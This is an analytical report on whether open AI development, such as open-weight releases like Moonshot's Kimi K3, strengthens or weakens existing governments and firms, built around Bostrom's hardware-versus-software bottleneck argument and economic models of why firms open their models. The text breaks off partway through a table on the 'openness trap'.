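# How open AI development affects the influence of existing governments and firms

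## The question and its terms

Open AI development means promptly releasing the code, algorithms and research findings behind AI systems for anyone to use. The term now often includes releasing trained models that anyone can download and run. Such releases may strengthen or weaken the governments and companies that already hold power. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the effect depends on whether hardware or software is the scarcer input.

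A recent example is Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026 and had posted online in trained form by 27 July. K3 came close to the best American systems on popular benchmarks and cost about a third as much to use as Opus 4.8, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to a Financial Times figure in The Week's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley*. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI sell closed models, which customers can reach only through the owner's product or paid interface, so a downloadable substitute threatens their income. Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, thought K3 had taken about $314 billion off the combined valuation estimates for the two companies, as International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* reported. Neither company was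 publicly traded at the time, so his figure is an estimate of a change in other estimates. Shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitors Zhipu and MiniMax also fell in Hong Kong, by 27.7% and 16.5%, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Launches Kimi K3*.

Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI, expects to gain. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that "free AI should be great for chips" (quoted in The Indian Express, *‘Free AI is great’*). He reasons that cheaper models attract more use, all of which has to run on chips. Investors at first disagreed. Nvidia's shares slipped 1.2% in one session, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, fell 12.5% in a week, according to Franco, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI*. Huang replied that the market had misunderstood K3. Nvidia has acted on his view by offering K3 to developers on its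 own platform. By late August it had also spent $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside and hire about 100 of its engineers. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia bets on open models to lift GPU usage*, interprets that deal as a bet on demand for chips. The loss to sellers of closed models and the gain to Nvidia are both still partly forecasts, and the forecast of Nvidia's gain comes from Nvidia itself.

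### What a developer can open

A developer decides separately about each thing it might release. Bostrom listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and organisational goals, and treated openness as a matter of degree in each. He pointed out that even the most open laboratory of the time could have been more open, for example by putting webcams in its meeting rooms. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) distinguished technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She also distinguished between parts of the code, since a developer could publish the objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving it.

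Bostrom's list has no separate entry for weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour, though most disputes about open AI now concern them. Unlike code and research papers, weights are the product of a training run. This matters for influence because whoever downloads them gets the result of somebody else's spending on chips, without the means to repeat the training.

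The table sorts K3 by these dimensions. Its sources are Outlook Business, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and the licence Moonshot AI attached to the files.

| Dimension | Status for Kimi K3 | What the public has | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Open | A technical report | The Decoder |
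| Code | Partly open | Some of the infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale | The Decoder |
| Training data | Closed | A description of how Moonshot collected the data | Neurohive |
| Weights | Open, with conditions | 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download | Willison |
| Capabilities | Largely open | Moonshot's own benchmark results and rankings by outside evaluators | Outlook Business |
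| Goals and plans | No commitment | A licence without any promise to release later models | Moonshot AI |

The licence for K3's weights lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, but it places conditions on some companies. A company that sells access to language models as a service, and whose group has revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt from both conditions. Willison notes that the licence for the previous model, K2, added only the display rule to a standard permissive text. The new clause applies to the large cloud companies that could otherwise have hosted K3 and kept all the revenue, but not to hobbyists,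 universities or most businesses.

Because of that clause, K3 is also not open-source AI in the strict sense, although Huang and much of the press call it open-source. The usual reference is the definition by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists the four freedoms it requires: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The definition also requires "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but not the data themselves. Some writers require the data too, including Jose in *After Jensen Huang’s exit, what lies ahead for Nvidia’s open-source AI ambitions?*. K3 does not grant the first freedom, since large hosting companies need permission. It is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download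 and run the trained parameters, usually without the training data or the full training code.

Most releases called "open" are of this kind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable ones and found none that came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Fuller releases exist. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. Smith and colleagues relay a complaint about "open-washing", in which companies advertise a system as open to win over regulators and customers while withholding the parts outsiders would need to scrutinise or reuse it. The missing parts matter to anyone trying to depend less on a supplier. A ministry that holds only the weights can adapt the model and run it on its own machines for as long as it likes, but it cannot rebuild the model from scratch, so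 for the next generation it has to wait for whatever the original developer chooses to release.

A company that sells closed models can still be open in other ways. Anthropic keeps its weights private and does not disclose how many parameters its best models have. Yet its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes who will control the company and what public purpose it must pursue. Of the filing's 335 pages, 93 deal with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A single scale from closed to open would therefore misplace either Moonshot or Anthropic.

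### Who counts as a status quo power

Status quo powers are the governments, firms and elites that hold wealth and political power before advanced AI arrives. Bostrom asked whether influence over the future would be distributed in line with existing wealth and political power, and he included ordinary people in proportion to what they have. This framing is too coarse for examining evidence, because an open model can help one holder of power at the expense of another.

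The dominant states are the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Smaller states have laws, tax revenue and sometimes public supercomputers, as Switzerland does, but mostly depend on foreign companies for the strongest models. Large, long-established firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had profitable businesses in software, advertising, cloud services or chips before the current AI boom, and would still have them if the price of AI models fell to zero. AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot earn their money mainly from models. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from its AI tools, and TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* adds that the company has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on.

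These groups overlap. Google trains frontier models, and both Google and Amazon are shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, so they share in its losses. They also rent out the machines on which people run free models that compete with Anthropic's. Late in 2026 Amazon released its first open-weight model. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* cites Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, who thinks open models may steer work towards their makers' cloud services and hardware but is uncertain whether this will bring lasting revenue.

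Incumbents do not act as a bloc either. In the week that Huang defended K3, the US Treasury Secretary was considering putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Two days after Huang's interview, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Whether a company sells models does not fully explain its position. Google and OpenAI added their names within days, while Anthropic did not, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026, *一个中国开源模型，引发整个硅谷科技巨头地震*). Signing commits a company to little, though, and Google and OpenAI both stayed out of the alliance for open and secure AI that Nvidia founded on 27 July, whose members contribute models, data and tools.

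The rise of AI laboratories makes comparison with older writing awkward because the incumbents have changed. Bostrom named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu as companies with leading AI researchers, and mentioned OpenAI as "recently announced". Anthropic, founded in 2021, is now an incumbent by any ordinary standard. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and press reports put its expected value above $1 trillion. Its position may not be secure, since it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers.

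A finding that free models force laboratories to cut their prices can mean that openness helps or hurts incumbents, depending on the year used to define them. In 2016, Bostrom contrasted existing governments and elites with "some particular group that happens to be successful in the AI field", and gave a laboratory as an example of such a group. On that baseline, the price cuts protect incumbents from a newcomer, but on a 2026 baseline they take income from an incumbent, since the laboratory is now one of the most valuable companies in the world.

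### Influence, concentration and stability

Whether incumbents keep their share of influence is a separate question from whether power becomes more concentrated. Power becomes more concentrated when a small group gains control over decisions that others can no longer check, whether or not the group held power before. Political stability means that a political order persists without coup, collapse or war, even if the order is a bad one.

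The Russian revolution of 1917 shows that all of these can change independently. The nobility and the industrialists lost nearly everything, so the incumbents' share of influence collapsed. But power did not disperse, because one party soon held it and tolerated no outside check. The old order broke down into civil war, and the order that replaced it lasted until 1991.

Arguments about open AI often confuse the concentration of power with the influence of incumbents. Jensen Huang and other technology leaders warn that restrictions on open weights could concentrate power among a few closed providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). They may well be right, but that would not imply that open weights reduce the influence of incumbents. Several of the companies making the argument are themselves among the largest incumbents.

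Power can also become concentrated inside a newcomer. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, will elect the majority of the board. Whether this arrangement concentrates power depends on how well the trust checks the founders, regardless of whether they are newcomers or incumbents.

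Bostrom also considered what he called a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could reflect the wishes of many people or of only a few, so someone can oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a singleton, for instance to prevent wars or the release of engineered pathogens.

### Relative and absolute gains

Influence is an actor's ability to shape outcomes that others are also trying to shape, so it depends on what the others can do. Suppose three actors have 60, 30 and 10 units of AI capability, and take each one's share of the total as a rough measure of influence. If a free model doubles everyone's capability, they have 120, 60 and 20 units, and their shares stay the same. If it instead adds 20 units to each, they have 80, 50 and 30, and the smallest actor's share rises from 10% to almost 19%. But actors that already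 have more hardware and skill may benefit more. The result might then be 180, 60 and 12, which gives the smallest actor a fifth more capability than it had before but reduces its share to below 5%.

K3 partly fits this last pattern. The download is free, but running the model locally takes hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington. That is a small sum for a bank or a finance ministry but more than a village clinic could raise. Small models spread more evenly. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Such models may improve their harvests considerably without changing the balance of influence between the US government, the Chinese government and Nvidia.

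Influence can also shift without any gain in capability. A company that moves from a rented closed model to an equally good one on its own servers can do the same work, but its former supplier can no longer raise the price or cut off the company's access. The July letter emphasized this benefit of not depending on a single vendor.

Theoretical arguments and economic models can show the direction of an effect if certain assumptions hold. Historical precedent shows how the powerful fared when earlier technologies spread. Experiments measure what small groups can do with a model that they could not do without it. Market data and counts of computing power show who currently uses what, who earns from it and who owns it. Researchers can also infer from states' conduct what governments expect to gain or lose, though the actual outcome may differ.

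## Bostrom's argument that the answer depends on the bottleneck

Bostrom discussed the influence of status quo powers in three paragraphs, published in 2016 in a report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and almost unchanged in *Global Policy* in 2017. He argued that the effect of openness depends on the bottleneck, meaning the input whose scarcity limits how capable an actor's AI can be. He expected openness to favour those who already have wealth and power if the bottleneck is hardware, and small groups that may have neither if it is software. He thought it unclear which would be the bottleneck, so he called the overall effect ambiguous.

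### When hardware is scarce

Developers differ in their algorithms, their computing power and their data. If all can use the same algorithms, or even the same source code, computing power and possibly data determine whose AI is better.

Bostrom considered computing power a fairly conservative source of influence, because many actors in many countries own some, money can buy more, and governments can control it to a degree. Algorithmic breakthroughs in closed development are more "lumpy, stochastic, and local", so they may come rarely, by luck and in one place. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. If hardware is the bottleneck, influence after advanced AI arrives should therefore follow the wealth and power that existed before it. He left open whether that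 is desirable. Anyone who prefers control by existing governments, elites and ordinary people to control by a lucky laboratory has a reason to favour openness.

Uneven ownership of chips affects which status quo powers gain, but it does not refute the argument, which compares hardware with breakthroughs. Most AI chips are in American data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), although the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Smith and colleagues point out that limited access to computing power keeps influence with a small set of actors even when code or models are open. If hardware is the bottleneck, the US government and the largest cloud companies would therefore gain influence, while a rich country without data centres might lose it.

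Government control of hardware is uncertain too. *The Closing Window* warns that smuggling and legal exports could put so many untracked chips into circulation that governments can no longer restrain AI development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), by contrast, warns that if a single vendor or country owns the technology for controlling chips, this could entrench incumbents and make everyone else dependent on them.

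The argument also assumes that secret algorithms give some developers a large advantage, since otherwise publishing them would do little to equalise developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the progress of language models into scale, advances shared across the field, techniques private to one developer and differences between individual models. It finds that private techniques matter less at the frontier than in smaller models that perform well on little computing power. The computing power a model needs to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by almost 8,000 once the data include smaller ones. Shared and private techniques contributed equally to these savings. If the strongest developers already differ mainly in scale, publishing their methods would change the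 ranking among them only a little, and lower-ranked developers would gain more.

### What a hardware lead is worth

Bostrom did not estimate how much influence a given lead in hardware would bring. In this report's own illustration, two actors have the same algorithms, but one has ten times as much hardware, and each actor's influence is proportional to its hardware raised to a power b. The actor with more hardware then holds about 76% of the total influence if b is 0.5, 91% if b is 1, and 97% if b is 1.5.

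An actor's share of influence matches its share of hardware only when b equals 1. If b is lower, extra hardware brings diminishing returns, so the smaller actor has more influence than its share of hardware. When b is above 1, openness shifts the existing distribution of power further toward the biggest owners, whose share of influence exceeds their share of hardware.

The right value depends on what people want from AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and better shared algorithms. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any measure of performance that rises smoothly with computing power but has an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. The gap widens first, however,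 and may take a long time to shrink. On measures without a limit, the gap generally persists, closing only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

They also estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing power in training. Suppose one developer always has 90 times as much computing power as its rival, and their models make errors on 1% and 2% of the steps in a task. Their success rates per step are close, at 99% and 98%, but the better model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and the other only about 34. If general progress later cuts the error rates to 0.01% and 0.02%, the success rates per step become practically identical, but the better model can still complete tasks twice as long, now about 6,900 steps against 3,500.

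Customers with short, routine jobs will therefore stop caring who has more hardware, but those with very long jobs will still care. Fogelson and colleagues give chess as an example of a task with a limit that matters to people. It was once a surprise that a computer could beat the world champion, and now any budget smartphone can do it.

Their estimate also gives a rough value for b. If influence were proportional to the length of the tasks a model can complete, ten times the hardware would make those tasks only about 1.4 times longer. In that case b would be about 0.15, and the larger actor would have 59% of the total influence. However, an actor with ten times the hardware can also run ten times as many copies of a model. If influence were proportional to the amount of work done, b would be close to 1. And where only the best system is rewarded, as when a government awards a contract to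 the top scorer, the actor with more hardware could win every time by a tiny margin.

Reaching a capability first may also matter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of a more efficient algorithm. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every actor gets more performance from its budget. The largest investor reaches a new capability first, and is well ahead by the time an actor with a moderate budget reaches it. Publishing an efficient algorithm would then spread existing capabilities widely, while whoever owns the most hardware would reach the next ones first.

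### When one idea is missing

Bostrom's argument in the other direction is that open research reduces the advantage of large groups. If development is completely closed, every group has to make all the discoveries and build all the components itself. This favors large groups disproportionately, because a group twice the size is more than twice as likely to win. If everyone publishes, the winner may be whoever adds the last insight to the shared ideas, and a group's chances are roughly proportional to its size. Bostrom was most concerned about a hardware overhang, in which enough computing power already exists for one new algorithm to cause a sudden jump in capability. Openness would then make it more likely that a small group, or even "a guy in a garage", gains control of the future.

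He illustrated the point in a note with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Key ideas arrive at random, at a rate of r for each researcher-year, and building the AI takes k of them. The chance that one researcher finds a particular idea within y years is

p = 1 − e^(−ry).

A group of n researchers working together has the higher chance

q = 1 − e^(−nry).

The chance of finding all k ideas is p^k for the lone researcher and q^k for the group. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed, and this ratio rises steeply with the number of ideas.

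Bostrom gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. If ry is 0.001, a lone researcher has about one chance in a thousand of finding a given idea in the period. A group of 100 is then about 95 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher if one idea is missing, and about 860,000 times as likely if three are. The table compares the same group with 1,000 researchers who each work alone.

| Ideas still missing | Chance that the group finds them all | Chance that at least one lone researcher does |
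|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.086% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |

With three ideas missing, the group is about 860 times as likely to succeed as all the lone researchers put together, although they outnumber its members ten to one. Publishing one idea leaves the group well ahead, but publishing two puts the lone researchers ahead. If the race for the last idea continues until somebody finds it, the lone researchers together win about 91% of the time. If nothing is published and the race continues until somebody has all three ideas, the group wins more than 98% of the time. Publishing two ideas makes the group about 110 times as likely to succeed, but it helps the lone researchers far more.

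Some of the model's simplifications make little difference to its results. If the ideas have to come in a fixed order, because each builds on the one before, the group's advantage for three ideas changes only from about 860,000 to about 930,000. Differences in talent matter more, because the formulas use only the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. One person who has ideas at 100 times the usual rate would equal the whole group. The advantage of large organisations in closed development therefore depends on few such people working outside them.

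The number of outsiders matters just as much. In an open race for a single idea, a group's chance of winning equals its share of all researchers (adjusted for productivity). The 91% figure depends on there being ten times as many lone researchers as group members. If there were only 50 lone researchers, they would win a third of the races. Incumbents that employ most of the world's AI researchers would still usually win under full openness, though less often than before.

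It is also uncertain whether small groups can find important ideas without large amounts of hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models of the time, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power behind each. Developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly one server's worth. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose inventors trained all the models in their paper on a single machine with eight older chips. However, they worked at Google, a large incumbent.

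Excluding innovations that took almost no computation to test, the computation used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If these trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which few individuals own. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true amounts, including failed attempts and later tests at scale, were probably higher. He also had no access to closed laboratories' private discoveries. His figures make it plausible that a small group could add a key idea, but this becomes less plausible each year as the hardware requirement rises.

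A group that finds the last idea also has to profit from it before others do. Under full openness it would publish the idea, and anyone with more hardware could use it. To control the future, the group would have to keep the idea secret or exploit it very quickly. Bostrom noted elsewhere in the paper that copying an idea takes time, so its originator can have a temporary monopoly even without secrecy. But someone already owns the idle computing power in a hardware overhang. Unless the group's algorithm needs very little of it, the group will need machines from a cloud company or a government, which may then share control.

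*What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence* (Reddel, 2020), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, discusses the passage directly. Reddel accepts the division into hardware-constrained and software-constrained worlds, but concludes that openness in a software-constrained world would probably give a single actor a monopoly of control. Bostrom claimed only that a small group's chances would rise. Reddel restates the argument without testing its premises, and the key-ideas model does not support the stronger conclusion, since a large group with many researchers can still win an open race.

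### Ideas that need hardware

Research suggests that hardware and software are less separate than this section has assumed so far in treating one of them as the scarce input. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some algorithmic innovations help more when a developer has more computing power. Its estimates, which rely partly on extrapolation, attribute most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of these innovations. One was the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM. The other was a better way of balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data.

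Publishing such an idea makes it available to everyone, but some actors benefit more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sketches an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available computing power. That limit is proportional to the square of computing power. If the shared algorithms were good enough to bring everyone to their limit, an actor with ten times the hardware of another would have 100 times the capability. This corresponds to a b of 2 in the earlier illustration and gives the larger actor 99% of the total. A sudden algorithmic discovery would bring a limited gain until someone had built the machines to use it. In a hardware overhang, the owners of existing machines would be best placed to benefit.

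The same work acknowledges that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time. Barnett similarly expects researchers with little computing power to look for ideas that need less of it. If so, future ideas will favour owners of large amounts of computing power less than past ideas did, especially if smaller laboratories do more of the research. Fogelson and colleagues add that even progress that favours scale does not prevent smaller developers from catching up with larger ones on measures with an upper limit, though it delays them.

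Openness does not necessarily favour small groups when the bottleneck is a shortage of ideas. If the missing idea works only on a very large cluster, the cluster's owner gains from openness, just as it would if hardware were the bottleneck.

### Large laboratories and the role of data

Bostrom's argument about the last idea explicitly assumes that large research groups are more representative of status quo powers, or more often under their control, than a randomly chosen small group. He had large corporations and national projects in mind. Some of today's largest research groups belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are newcomers by his 2016 baseline, so closed development also gives newcomers the advantage of size. Openness would reduce that advantage and could protect older governments and firms from the laboratories, even if ideas are scarce. If the laboratories now count as incumbents,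 his original reasoning applies again.

Data complicate the argument further, because many important data sets were proprietary, many others were public, and Bostrom could not say which kind would be most important at the critical time. He added in another note that a data set is often useful mainly for one application, and that researchers developing general techniques can usually substitute another. If so, data would matter less for the race to advanced AI than for the markets in which people use AI.

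If data became the bottleneck, openness about algorithms would increase the influence of the actors with the best data, who are not always the richest or most powerful. A health ministry with good patient records or a social network with a billion users may have data that a wealthier bank cannot buy. Incumbents would benefit, but not in proportion to their wealth. Fogelson and colleagues list proprietary data as one reason a frontier company's improvements may not spread. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, but if some progress remained shared, they would still catch up in the long run on measures with an upper limit.

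### How openness affects nationalisation

A government can also gain influence by taking control of the leading developer. Bostrom argued that openness makes this easier or harder, depending on what the developer discloses. If the developer is open about its capabilities, a government can see when and where it would have to intervene to keep control of advanced AI. Openness about science and code makes nationalisation harder, because development spreads across more organisations and countries, and each organisation has less private material to seize. A culture of openness might also make researchers more hostile to control by governments or corporations.

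On this reasoning, the easiest target is a company that announces what its systems can do but keeps the technology to itself. A government that took over such a company would gain technology that nobody else had. It would gain less by seizing the developer of an open-weight model. The Chinese government could take over Moonshot AI, for example, but it could not recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people in other countries have already downloaded. It would still gain the company's staff, its unpublished work and control over later releases.

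If hardware is the bottleneck, a government can requisition data centres on its territory even when the code that runs on them is public. In that case, openness about code offers little protection against a state with many data centres, and somewhat more against a state with few. Nationalisation also shifts influence between status quo powers, since the state gains at the expense of the company's shareholders, who may be large incumbents. Bostrom did not conclude whether government control would be better or worse overall, and thought that might depend on who would otherwise control the technology.

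### Openness that a developer can reverse

Bostrom saw some sense in a developer publishing freely while advanced AI is far off and stopping when it comes close. Information released early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness might bring its economic benefits without making the race closer at the end. But this strategy would give up one of the main reasons for being open, the hope of preventing a monopoly on the benefits of AI, because a developer that can close again at any time has made no credible commitment to share them.

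Openness can become binding if it becomes a strong norm among researchers or if developers make promises they cannot easily abandon. Competitors who trusted such a promise would expect to share in the benefits even if they lost the race, so they would have less reason to put speed before safety. Bostrom also noted that if closed developers can open up more easily than open ones can close, developers who start open lose flexibility they would have kept by staying closed.

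OpenAI shows that a developer's early publications may not be a promise to share later technology, and that a rival who treats them as one can be mistaken. Willison (2024) reproduced a passage by Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's co-founders, who expected that as advanced AI drew nearer "it will make sense to start being less open". He took "Open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it exists, which he thought was possible without sharing the science. Early openness was useful for recruitment. Sutskever shared Bostrom's premise that hardware becomes the deciding factor when code is freely available, but he feared that someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware would use the published work to build an unsafe AI. OpenAI's best models are now closed.

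Reddel worried about the opposite problem, that developers would become stuck in the most open position. In the thesis's model, earlier choices about openness influence later ones, with a bias towards more openness. To avoid getting stuck, Reddel recommends minimal openness about science, code, data and development tools, but maximal openness about safety techniques, goals and the membership of ethics boards. OpenAI's history is evidence against the model as a prediction for individual companies, but it does not show that a whole research community could become closed as easily.

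Reversing a policy of openness also does not undo earlier releases, since copies of published papers and weights stay in circulation. How much influence an ageing open model preserves for its users depends on the limits that Fogelson and colleagues describe. A tax office may be able to sort forms correctly with the same model for years, whereas an intelligence service competing with a better-equipped rival may find it obsolete within months.

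## Economic models of why firms open their AI and who gains

Bostrom's argument begins once a developer has decided to publish. Economists also ask why a firm would give away a model it has spent heavily on. The reason affects who gains, because a firm that opens a model for profit chooses what to release with its own position in mind.

### Why a firm gives a model away

Complements are products that people use together, so demand for one rises when the other becomes cheaper. A company that sells one of them gains if competition drives down the price of the other. *Laws of Tech*, an essay on this strategy, gives the personal computer as a classic example. Microsoft sold the operating system and benefited when PC hardware became cheap and interchangeable, at IBM's expense. The essay explains many of Google's ventures into browsers, phones and fibre-optic networks in the same way. It draws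 on a 2002 piece by Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager.

The complement of an AI model is the machine that runs it. Suppose customers pay $4 per job, with $2 going to the model's owner and $2 to rent the machine. A cloud company supplies all the machines and earns a $1 profit on each rental. Its own model handles a tenth of the jobs, and a laboratory's closed model handles the rest. With a billion jobs a year, the cloud company makes $200 million from its model, before the cost of building it, and $1 billion from its machines.

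Now the cloud company releases a model good enough to drive all model fees to zero, so a job costs $2. If customers order twice as many jobs, the company loses its $200 million in fees but makes $2 billion on machines. Its profit rises from $1.2 billion to $2 billion, while the laboratory loses all of its $1.8 billion in fees.

Customers in this example spend $4 billion a year both before and after the release, so every dollar that model owners lose goes to machine rental. The newsletter A Letter a Day applies this reasoning to chip makers, arguing that whatever a closed laboratory charges for its model is money that does not reach them. That is exactly true only if total spending stays the same. More generally, the release pays if the number of jobs grows by more than

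(share of model market × model fee) ÷ (share of machine market × profit per rental).

The cloud company needs 20% growth to break even. It would need 40% if it supplied only half of the machines, and 100% if it supplied all the machines but its own model handled half of the jobs. A laboratory that rents its machines can never break even this way. The strategy therefore suits firms with a large share of the complement and a small share of the model market, which describes Nvidia better than OpenAI.

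A firm may also open a model to weaken a rival, since a rival that earns less from this year's model has less to spend on the next. Openness can also help with recruitment, as it did for OpenAI in its early years. It can also let a firm set a standard, and Smith and colleagues give the example of PyTorch, a free software library that Meta originally developed for building AI models. A firm that controls such a platform can shape the designs, working methods and benchmarks that the rest of the field uses by default.

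*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, to estimate what owners gain and lose by opening their models. Its preliminary estimates put the short-run benefits at less than half of the short-run costs. Jamison and Yu argue that owners make up the difference later, because outside developers adapt the open model and the owner learns from their work how to build a better one that attracts more users. However, they infer the size of this later benefit by assuming that the owners' decisions to open their models were profitable. If owners had a motive that the calculations leave out, such as hurting a rival, the estimates could wrongly count its value as a benefit from improving the next model.

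### Learning that ties a customer to one model

Openness can help an AI developer attract paying customers, but it can also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor later. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this trade-off using an economic model with three firms and two periods. The incumbent, an established developer, sells access to an AI model. The deployer builds an application on it for end users, as the coding company Cursor does with models from several developers. The entrant offers a competing AI model in the second period.

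In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a degree of openness, which covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort improves the application, which increases its use and the deployer's revenue. In the second period, both developers make offers, and the deployer stays with the incumbent or switches, then adapts the model it has chosen.

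Let Q be the deployer's effort, η the incumbent's openness in the first period, w its fee, θ the deployer's revenue per unit of use, and c the difficulty of adaptation. Adapting the model in the first period costs cQ²/(1 + η), so the most profitable effort is

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/(2c).

Openness and a low fee both raise effort. Through use, the deployer gains experience with the incumbent's model, and this divides the cost of adapting it again by 1 + kQ, where k is the strength of learning specific to that model. But the incumbent's disclosures also make the entrant's model easier to adapt, dividing that cost by 1 + η. In the second period both developers choose full openness, since there is no later period in which it could cost them the customer, and both charge the low fee. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if

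kQ ≥ η.

In words, its private experience must be worth at least as much as the knowledge the incumbent made public.

For a given fee, more openness always increases revenue until the customer leaves, so the incumbent needs to compare only three strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to the values from one of their illustrations: θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

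| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Deployer switches to the entrant |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Deployer stays |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14, rising to 1.5 | Deployer stays |

When learning is weak, the incumbent could keep its customer, the deployer, only by disclosing very little, which would reduce current revenue too much. So it opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Once learning is strong enough to make the deployer worth keeping, the incumbent cuts openness by almost four-fifths. When learning is stronger still, the incumbent lowers its fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains a lot of experience. It can then disclose much more without losing the deployer. Depending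 on the fees and costs, one or more of these three strategies may never be the best choice.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The two base models are equally capable, the entrant arrives whatever the incumbent does, and the deployer considers only its current-period profit. Experience with one model does not help with the other, but openness helps the entrant's model as much as the incumbent's. Xu and colleagues also restrict k to values (below 0.267 in the illustration) at which a fully open incumbent always loses the customer.

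The incumbent must also be able to charge for access to a model it has opened. Alibaba does this by releasing its Qwen models and charging to run them on its own cloud. But if the weights are free for everyone, another cloud company can run the same model for less, which makes Harvest's high fee hard to sustain. Moonshot's licence for K3 reduces this risk by placing conditions on large hosting companies. The economic model fits such conditional releases better than unrestricted ones.

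### The openness trap

A government might respond to Defend by requiring full openness. In the model, this raises total welfare, which is the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users. The fee is already high, so the incumbent has no reason to raise it further, and the deployer can adapt both AI models more cheaply. The requirement has no effect under Harvest.

Under Dominate, the same rule can do harm. The incumbent charged little because it expected to keep the customer. Full openness removes that expectation, so the incumbent moves to Harvest and raises the fee. The openness trap occurs when the resulting loss in the first period exceeds the gain in the second from a cheaper switch to the entrant. The table shows the calculation for k = 0.26, with the other values unchanged.

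| Outcome | No rule | Full openness required |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| First-period effort | 5.4 | 3.1 |
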